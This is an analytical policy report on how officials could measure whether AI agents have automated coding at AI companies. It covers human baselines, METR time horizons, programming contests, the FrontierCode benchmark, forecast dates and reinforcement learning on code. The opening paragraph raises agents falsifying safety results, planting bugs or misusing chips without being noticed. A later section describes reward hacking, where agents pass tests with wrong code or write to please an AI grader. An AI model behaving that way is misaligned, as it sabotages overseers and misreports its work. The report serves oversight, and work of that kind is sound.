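A notice from the second company would still be useful to officials. Clymer and colleagues distinguish the risks of rapid improvement from the risks of automation itself, which do not depend on speed. Agents that write most of a lab's code could falsify the results of safety experiments, plant bugs, or use the company's chips for unapproved purposes, and fewer people would be reading the code closely enough to notice. A government that tracked only the pace of progress would not learn that a company had automated most of its coding.

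### What an official could check

No company will lay off its engineers to find out whether it has an automated coder, so an agency would have to rely on the company's opinion about a hypothetical or on indirect signs. Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code agents write, whether agents can do jobs that take researchers weeks, and how useful technical staff find them. The amount of code is the easiest of these to audit but also the easiest to misread, as Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code showed. An agency might learn more from the share of code changes that no person reviewed, or from how much work stopped on a day when the agents were down.

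Outsiders can test replacement more easily than speedup. They can give an agent a fixed set of jobs and compare its results with the times of skilled people, without asking anyone to stop using AI. They can repeat the test on every new model, including one the company has only just begun to use. The test measures ability on the chosen jobs, not whether AI can replace a workforce, but officials could at least see the same evidence as the company.

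OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent" threshold shows why those jobs need to be specified. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 critique, points out that the framework gives no criterion for distinguishing such an agent from models that already beat people at narrow tasks. It adds that outside evaluators tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement, so only OpenAI judged whether it had crossed its own threshold.

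An agency could not easily run a trial of uplift itself, because it would need engineers willing to work without agents and a company willing to lose their output. It could require a survey instead, though Anthropic's staff surveys for two of its models had fewer than 20 participants. METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may be less biased about the gains than the engineers. Repeating the questions every few months would show a trend even if each answer were too high. But companies would know what the answers were for, and a manager who knew that answering "double" would trigger a report to the government might give a smaller number.

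The pace of progress is closest to what a government fears, but almost all the evidence for it is inside the company. An agency would need a measure of capability that stayed comparable from model to model, a baseline from before AI did much of the work, and some way to separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff and chips. METR had unusually wide access to Anthropic, but it found that much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and both its investigators and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it.

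A test based on the pace of progress also detects acceleration late. OpenAI calls its own test a lagging indicator and requires the faster rate to last several months. Anthropic avoids some of that delay by counting progress it expects, but a regulator cannot check a forecast the way it can check a test result.

If an agency has to choose one kind of test, it could observe replacement on fixed jobs soonest and most reliably. But that test alone would have missed the company with 500 indispensable engineers, which evidence from late 2026 suggests is the more likely case. Anthropic and OpenAI both guard against this by joining the two kinds of test with an "or", so a company whose progress has already accelerated can meet the threshold before AI can replace its staff. Anthropic also suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that bring lighter obligations. A duty to notify could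 be one of those obligations.

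## Which engineers should the AI have to beat?

Outsiders can give an agent a fixed set of jobs, but the result means little until people have done the same jobs. Those people's measured performance is the human baseline. Testers can raise or lower it substantially by changing whom they recruit, what they pay, how long they allow, which tools they permit or how they score the work.

### How testers build a baseline

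METR's time-horizon measurements rest on more than 800 attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the recruits as professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' relevant experience on average. On most of the longer tasks, they worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times, recorded screens and sound to prevent cheating, and discarded attempts in which someone used a forbidden AI tool.

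Other comparison groups would set very different bars. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits a study of general human abilities, but an agent would write better code than most of these adults long before it could replace an engineer. David Rein of METR says in Filan's interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR wants people with a reasonable amount of expertise who would naturally do such tasks at work.

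People with reasonable expertise can be much slower than those who know the code. On five issues from METR's own software, hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If a job takes a contractor 15 hours and a maintainer one hour, an agent that finishes in half an hour is 30 times as fast as the contractor, the speed the superhuman coder definition requires, but only twice as fast as the maintainer.

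Pay matters because people give up on long, tedious tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI systems with METR's data on how often people succeeded, which METR plays down because the participants had weak incentives. A curve fitted to those data puts human success on 16-hour tasks at 22%. Using that curve, the post projected that AI would become more reliable than people at tasks of every length in September 2026. If better-motivated people would succeed half the time, the projected date moved to late December 2026, and if they would succeed 80% of the time, it moved to April 2027. These dates extrapolate a short trend, but the assumption about motivation alone shifts the forecast by about seven months.

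The choice of human baseline can have an absurdly large effect on a single model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops below that of people. The follow-up post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's existing baselines, which gave it a horizon of more than 800,000 years. Assuming that well-paid engineers would do about twice as well on the longest tasks cut the horizon to 35.9 minutes. When two success curves nearly overlap, a small shift in one moves their crossing point enormously.

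METR times only successful attempts, so 286 of about 460 attempts counted on its main set of longer tasks. Some people who failed might have succeeded with more time, so leaving them out makes the tasks look shorter than they are for a typical recruit. Rein said using the failures properly would take more participants.

The scoring method can make the test easier or harder to pass. If a task has a numerical score, testers need to set a pass mark, and an agent just below it gets no credit. Automatic scoring can also overstate agents' ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' performance drops substantially when METR judges their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

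A claim that an AI beat "experts" is therefore hard to interpret without details about the experts and the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. A notice about coding could include the same facts.

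### Median, 90th percentile and best on RE-Bench

RE-Bench, METR's set of AI R&D tasks, shows how much the choice of person matters when the tasks stay the same. In one task, participants must repair a neural network after part of it has been scrambled in an unknown way. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The median human score is 0.12 at two hours and 0.66 at eight hours. The 90th percentile is about 1.22, and Lifland and Jurkovic expected the best person to score 1.5.

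An April 2025 forecast put the best AI agent at roughly 0.6 and fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, with a ceiling of about 2. The curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. If the rise from 0.6 to 1.5 took 18 months, the same curve gives a date for crossing every human standard. On such a curve, ln(score / (2 − score)) rises at a constant rate. It goes from −0.85 at a score of 0.6 to 1.10 at 1.5, a rise of 1.95 in 18 months.

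| Human standard | Score | Logarithm | Crossing date on this curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median after two hours | 0.12 | −2.75 | Late 2023 |
| Median after eight hours | 0.66 | −0.71 | May 2025 |
| 90th percentile | 1.22 | 0.45 | April 2026 |
| Best person (estimate) | 1.5 | 1.10 | October 2026 |

These dates illustrate the arithmetic and are not a record of what agents did. But if an official asked only whether AI "beats human engineers on RE-Bench," the date of the first yes could vary by almost three years, depending on which engineers the tester had in mind. Even the dates for the two toughest standards are six months apart.

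The comparison also favoured the agents in ways the scores do not show. In the forecast, agents could work for 16 hours and keep the best of several attempts, while people had up to eight hours. However, Lifland and Jurkovic made the test harder for agents by requiring that a model cost no more per task than a person.

### Programming contests

Unlike METR's baseline, contests have many of the world's best performers trying as hard as they can. They also have a common deadline, a neutral judge and an incentive to win. At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, first place in each division paid a million yen, and a winner who also beat OpenAI's agent would have received 600,000 more, according to the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026).

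AI systems have now beaten the best people in several of these contests. In the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, with credit only for perfect solutions. The best human team solved 11, OpenAI's system solved all 12, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini system solved 10. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that OpenAI's models could run and test their code but had no internet access.

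People stayed ahead a little longer at AtCoder, whose heuristic division sets an optimisation problem with no perfect answer. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reported that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's model there by about 9.5% after ten hours in 2025. In July 2026 the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match it, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

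In the algorithm division, which demands exact solutions, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reported that the system was stuck on two of the problems for hours. A few weeks later, an AI system beat the top contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main contest for secondary school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the AI scored 535.4 out of 600 and the contestant 498.27, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions.

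A trigger tied to elite contests would therefore already have fired, in September 2025 or July 2026 depending on the contest, yet AI companies still depended on their engineers in late 2026. Contest problems come with a complete statement and an automatic judge. Dębiak described AtCoder's algorithm problems as heavy on thinking and fairly easy to implement, which is nearly the reverse of much engineering work. Contestants don't have to understand half a million lines of other people's code, question whether the request makes sense, or write code that colleagues can maintain for years.

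Contests also tend to limit time rather than computing power. OpenAI's 2026 system came with software for using more computing power during the contest. But the cost can be modest. Sakana AI reported that its agent won another AtCoder optimisation contest, against 804 people, with $1,300 worth of computing. A regulator using contest results would need to know the computing cost each time, because the definition of a superhuman coder depends on cost as well as skill.

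### Maintainers who decide what to merge

A maintainer is responsible for a piece of software and decides whether to merge proposed changes into its code. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to test whether maintainers would merge an agent's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own code, spending over 40 hours on each, or at least 6,000 hours in total.

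The maintainers listed the faults that would make them reject a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for qualities such as good tests, good style and staying within the scope of the request. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in an earlier benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, so the agent has to work out more of what the maintainer wants.

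This standard covers much of what contests omit, and it catches code that passes its tests but that no careful engineer would accept. But FrontierCode's results include no human competitors. The best models still fell well short of full marks in late 2026, but those scores alone don't show whether a strong engineer would have done better under the same rules. The benchmark also doesn't compare the models' speed with people's. Its 36 projects are open source, whereas an AI company's training systems are private and may reward different habits. Maintainers also judge partly by taste, so one might object to a change that another would merge.

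### The company's own engineers

The superhuman coder definition compares the AI with the company's best engineer on the company's own work, which is the hardest standard. Public evidence about that comparison is scarce. The closest may be a hiring test at Anthropic, in which applicants make code run faster on a simulated AI chip. Hume, who designed the test, writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that more than 1,000 people have taken it since early 2024.

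The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reports that earlier versions of Claude outperformed more than half of applicants on the test, and that Opus 4.5 then matched the top scores within the two-hour limit. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here* reports that the model beat every human candidate when the best of its many attempts was used. A company could therefore describe the same model on the same test as "level with the best" or "better than anyone". However, both results compare Claude only with applicants doing a two-hour exercise, none of whom knew Anthropic's systems.

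A test on the company's own code would compare the agent with engineers who know that code well. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a maintainer who remembers past bugs in the same software, guesses the cause of a new one, and knows whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. If an agent beat such a person, the strongest objection to outside benchmarks would no longer apply. But the result would be hard to compare across companies, and outsiders could not repeat the test without access to private code. The company might also have trained the agent on that code, including its engineers' earlier solutions to the same problems.

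### Who is the best engineer?

Even with full access, a tester would have to decide what "best" means. Suppose three engineers each specialise in one of three tasks. Each needs two hours for their own task and seven for each of the others, so any one of them would take 16 hours to do all three. An agent that finishes the set in half an hour is 32 times as fast. But if each task goes to its specialist, the work takes six hours, and the agent is only 12 times as fast. The agent therefore meets the thirtyfold requirement only when it is compared with one engineer doing all three tasks.

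The specialist comparison is closer to the definition, which requires the agents to work in any researcher's area of expertise. Taken too far, it becomes a comparison with the fastest time anyone has ever achieved on each task. That record improves as more people try, even if they are equally skilled, because someone will get lucky. A workable rule would have to name the specialists before they start and average their results over several tasks in each area.

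METR's figures don't settle which engineers the AI should have to beat, because different recruits succeeded at different tasks and the published times are averages over whoever succeeded. The choice matters a lot. Lifland's ten-year time horizon for a superhuman coder assumes METR's kind of tasks and way of timing people, and it shrinks to about six months if the tasks are real work and the times come from the best people with strong incentives.

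### Long tasks and engineers who use AI

The tasks that matter most take weeks, and timing people on them is expensive. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Kwa and colleagues use a rate of $143.61 an hour, the average pay of a mid-level Google engineer, which puts a month-long attempt of 167 hours at about $24,000. A hundred such tasks with three attempts each would cost about $7.2 million, and the best engineers at an AI company earn far more.

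Failed attempts would raise the cost. The curve fitted to METR's data implies that people would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks, so each success would take roughly 33 attempts and cost roughly $800,000. The true success rate is probably higher, because the curve extrapolates from much shorter tasks and poorly motivated participants. Long projects also tend to need human graders, since few have a result that a program can check.

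*Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who now work with AI every day would be slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. In its hypothetical example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 takes 20 hours today without AI. A new baseline collected without AI would then make agents look two and a half times as fast as the old one would, even though the agents had not changed. Many engineers also refuse to work without AI, as METR found in its uplift trials. Older baselines avoid the problem, but they cover few long tasks and stay useful only while the tasks are secret enough to stay out of training data.

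Testers could instead let people use AI. ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to speed up a web service, left AI use unrestricted in 2026. whywaita (2026), in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, explains that the organisers therefore included many more elements than in earlier years, such as a service that already ran across five servers. Allowing AI reflects how engineers work now, but the comparison then measures what the engineer adds to the agent. If an agent working alone matches an engineer using the same agent, the engineer adds nothing, which is close to the automated coder test. The baseline would also rise with every new model.

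### Whether reviewers prefer the AI's work

A government may only need to know whether experienced reviewers prefer the agent's work to that of the company's engineers. To test this, the company would give the same jobs to the agent and to the engineers who would normally do them. The engineers could use any tools they like, including AI, and reviewers would choose which version to merge without knowing who wrote it. If they chose the agent's version in 65 of 100 pairs, the plausible range for the true share would be about 55% to 74%, so the result would be unlikely to be due to chance. Nobody would have to identify the best engineer or persuade anyone to work without AI.

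An exact baseline also matters less when the margin is large. On five issues in one organisation's code, METR's contractors took at most 18 times as long as its maintainers. An agent 1,000 times as fast as the contractors would therefore be at least 55 times as fast as the maintainers, so the tester could leave out the best engineer. The comparison would need repeating elsewhere before a regulator relied on it.

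Relying on reviewers' preferences also has weaknesses. Reviewers may recognise an agent's style, or favour tidy code with a subtle fault that appears months later. Counting wins gives a rare disaster the same weight as a trivial mistake. Engineers doing their normal jobs are also not the best in the company at everything, so an agent could win this test well before it became a superhuman coder. An early signal may be acceptable for a light duty such as a notice, and the company could report the agent's speed and cost alongside the reviewers' choices.

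## How close were coding agents by late 2026?

By November 2026 the best public agents could finish well-defined software tasks that take skilled people about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives that figure for recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, citing The Information, and adds that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The same generation of models did badly when METR tested their judgement, and public tests don't cover some of the things a superhuman coder would have to do.

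### METR's November update

The figures come from the capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November. METR had added software tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in its earlier set, and open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI R&D. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

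Both additions make measurement harder. Few people will spend weeks on a task for METR to time, so the human times for the longest tasks are increasingly estimates. Open-ended work needs human graders, who are slow and may disagree. Officials learn as little about progress from a test that every model fails as from one that every model passes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often sceptical of forecasts of rapid automation, welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

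### How METR computes a time horizon

Once METR has human times for its tasks, it runs an agent on each task six times and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, and the agent itself may need far less time.

An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose an agent's odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, and its 50% horizon is 40 hours. Its odds are then 1 to 1 on a 40-hour task, 2 to 1 on a 20-hour task and 4 to 1 on a 10-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is only 10 hours.

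The curve also does not describe every task of a given length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The doubling time has shortened considerably. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated the first three rates in this table, and Faisal reports the last. The growth per year follows from the doubling time.

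| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average to 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 revision, had already estimated growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November rate shows no slowdown yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a similar acceleration on several other measures after reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautioned that it might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

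Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated this measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In April Understanding AI noted that if task length kept doubling every six or seven months, models would reach week-long tasks in 2027.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in late November, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a reported 40 hours could be anywhere from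 about 17 to 92. A rule that triggered a warning at a fixed number of hours would be subject to the same error. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on harder tasks. If METR did, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart suggests.

Equal multiples on the chart are not always equal steps in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks cannot explain recent growth.

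### Why METR ran out of long tasks

METR can pin down an agent's time horizon only if it has some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The larger set was enough for only a few weeks. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

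*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the width of that interval to the test being nearly saturated. The model could do almost all the tasks, so a handful of successes or failures decided the result, and the human completion times for several of the longest tasks were guesses. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5, the most capable model at the time, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on its abilities. The model did too well for METR to find one, and it solved some tasks that no public model had solved before (METR, 2026). METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. Based partly on trends and information from Anthropic, it still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier R&D projects lasting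 several weeks.

### The company's own tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Work inside an AI company is messier, and agents' horizons on it appear to be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data that OpenAI and Google published on internal tasks with the METR horizons expected from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

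Part of the gap may come from whose working time was measured. METR times people who are new to the code, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the five issues where METR compared them. If OpenAI measured its tasks by how long its own staff would need, the same agent would have a far shorter horizon on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's, even if it were equally capable at both. That could explain much of the 33-fold difference, though at most a factor of 18 on METR's figures, and it would not explain the slower growth. Naam's comparison also uses reconstructed rather than measured horizons for METR.

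A government cares whether agents can do the work that produces the next model, and the internal figure comes closer to measuring that. But the company chooses the tasks, times them and decides whether to publish the results.

### Benchmarks built on real code

SWE-bench Verified, which was long the standard coding benchmark, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the fix. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests the company audited rejected correct solutions. A model may therefore pass because it remembers the answer, or fail even though its answer is right, so small differences near the top of the range mean very little.

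MirrorCode tests agents on larger jobs by having them rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. The original program defines what the copy should do, so success depends much more on managing a large project than on guessing what somebody wants.

FrontierCode, the benchmark in which open-source maintainers set out what they would refuse to merge, is a stronger test of that second ability. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, contrasts its tasks with one from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. That task asks for a faster version of a software library and specifies which functions matter, which to ignore, how the checker will compare results and that the new code must be at least 5,000 times as fast. FrontierCode's prompts specify less. For example, a prompt might report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug also exists in a neighbouring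 part, so an agent that fixes only the reported bug follows the prompt but leaves the software broken.

The new version has tasks from 55% more projects, and the maintainers' own solutions change 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1. It also has 43% more blocking criteria, the faults that reduce a solution's score to zero. Models did worse on it, and the weaker ones fell furthest:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Percentage points lost |
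|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A solution without blocking faults can still lose marks for quality, so the score is not the share of changes that maintainers would accept. The share of solutions without blocking faults must be at least 49.1%, and it would be about 61% if those solutions earned 80% of the available marks on average. On either figure, maintainers would still have to send back a large share of the work.

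### The gaps one by one

On the public evidence, none of the gaps Lifland and Jurkovic listed between a high benchmark score and a superhuman coder looks closed. Task length is the gap nearest to closing. To pass their test, an agent must complete month-long projects with clear instructions, about 167 hours of work each, 80% of the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours needs about two doublings to bring that horizon to 167 hours, which would take seven months at the current rate. If its 80% horizon is only 10 hours, as in the earlier example, it needs four doublings to pass the test, which it would do in early 2028.

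Agents' ability to work in large codebases is harder to judge. The test requires changes of more than 20,000 lines in codebases of over 500,000, and no benchmark described here has results at that scale. Agents work in big private codebases every day, and Anthropic's staff merge a lot of the code Claude writes. But people still choose the tasks and review the results, so this use doesn't show that an agent could make a change of that size by itself.

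The clearest remaining gap is in working from incomplete specifications. Lifland and Jurkovic require an agent to do month-long projects from a vague description, without being given tests. FrontierCode's tasks are much shorter, yet the best models still miss requirements in them that a careful contributor would infer. METR saw the same weakness in Mythos 5, which sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

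Nobody publishes a test of whether agents can handle parallel projects whose code has to fit together. METR wants each task to be a single unit of work that cannot be split into independent pieces, so it would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. That is sensible for measuring difficulty, but it leaves out the job of running training, experiment and analysis pipelines side by side. Published tests also don't cover the specialised knowledge needed for companies' own projects, because only the companies can test agents on those.

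Agents are probably still far from the speed required of a superhuman coder, which must be 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it is comparing them with contractors new to the code. If a contractor takes 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainer, an agent five times as fast as the contractor would take 1 to 3.6 times as long as the maintainer. METR does not publish exact times because they depend heavily on which provider runs the model. Cognition publishes the average cost of each attempt, but no human cost to compare it with. Only the company itself can check the condition that 30 agents per engineer fit within 5% of its computing budget.

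### Forecast dates

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level general AI. Their median dates, by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, by then forecasting the automated coder, pushed its dates back. It then moved them closer again, as shown in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and the August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland's first two dates come from *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), a news item on the April revision.

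| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

These are median dates for the automated coder, assuming companies go as fast as is technically feasible. They are very uncertain. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

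Much of the spread in forecasts came from uncertainty about the time horizon. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that changing this one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049. METR's model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's.

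By August the forecasters preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. Kokotajlo estimated the current speedup at 2 times and the speedup from an automated coder at 20 times, and assumed that the gain, meaning the speedup minus one, doubles every five months. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives November 2027. This method doesn't depend on an unknown horizon, but it does depend on uplift, which is also hard to measure.

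In the most recent revision, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The biggest single reason for the change was METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The forecasters took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had put the chance of reaching that level by November below 4%. Their estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method.

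The revision's section on dates covers the AI researcher and does not restate a date for the automated coder. But in the project's model, AI automates coding before research judgement, so an AI researcher in 2027 implies an automated coder by then. That would mean Lifland's forecast for the automated coder moved at least two years earlier within three months. The shift relies heavily on one investigation at one company, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

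In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace projected in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Yet the acceleration they infer from METR's work is five months ahead of the scenario. If both estimates are right, agents are less capable than the scenario projected but are speeding up research more.

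FutureSearch was the most sceptical contributor to the 2025 forecast. Its median guesses for the seven gaps add up to about 75 months of progress at the 2024 pace, compared with about 42 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic, though adding medians gives only a rough total. Starting from mid-2026, 75 months would end in late 2032. METR's horizon has since been doubling about 1.7 times as fast as it did in 2024, and if every gap closed faster in the same proportion, the date would move to early 2030. That may be too early, because FutureSearch expected the largest gap to be work without supplied tests, and agents are still weak at inferring unstated requirements.

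## Why might coding be automated before research judgement?

Coding agents improved quickly partly because a computer can check much of what they write. A company can train a model on a reward that a program calculates, such as whether code passes its tests, and repeat this millions of times without asking a person. Verifiable rewards like this are seldom available for research judgement.

### How reinforcement learning on code works

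A company might start with a bug that somebody has already fixed in an open-source project. It restores the broken version and keeps the tests that the fix made pass. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts the repair several times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.
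3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices in passing attempts become more likely and those in failing attempts less likely.
4. The adjusted model tries more tasks, and the cycle continues over many thousands of them.

In a common version of the third step, the algorithm compares each reward with the average for that task. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts for +0.75 and each failing one for −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. The company therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and must find harder ones as the model improves.

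Because nobody needs to read a passing attempt or know why it worked, the method takes little human effort, but the reward covers only what the tests check.

### When passing tests and good code diverge

Suppose a shop's software should take 10% off orders above £100, and the tests try orders of £80, £100 and £150. A model could write code that returns the right price for those three orders and the wrong price for most other orders above £100. It would still earn the full reward, and training would make the same trick more likely.

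Extra tests would catch that shortcut, but other faults can survive any number of tests. If a programmer writes the discount rule in four places instead of one, the program works perfectly until somebody changes the rule and misses one of the copies. The resulting bug might appear a year after the agent received its reward for the code. This is one reason agents that pass difficult tests still write changes that maintainers would refuse to merge.

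A company can have people or a second model grade the code for quality. But people are slow, and a model trained against an automatic grader learns to produce what that grader scores highly. In the newsletter post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but it matches what training on automatic rewards would tend to produce.

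Coding is only partly a checkable skill. Deciding how to organise a program so that colleagues can change it later is more like research judgement than passing a test.

### What research judgement lacks

Coding gives quicker feedback than research judgement. Tests on a bug fix usually finish in minutes, but a researcher who changes the mix of training data for a company's next large model may wait three months for the training run to finish, and longer to learn whether customers find the model more useful.

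Research judgement also gets few independent trials. A company that commits half its computing power to a new kind of model makes that decision once and can't rerun the year with the other choice. Even if the model turns out well, nobody can be sure why, because hundreds of other changes went into it too.

Questions of research judgement often have no agreed right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives the example of research on detecting when a model is deceptive, which depends on working out what the model believes and intends. Two experienced researchers can disagree about whether a detection method has succeeded, and no program can settle the disagreement.

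### Where the argument came from

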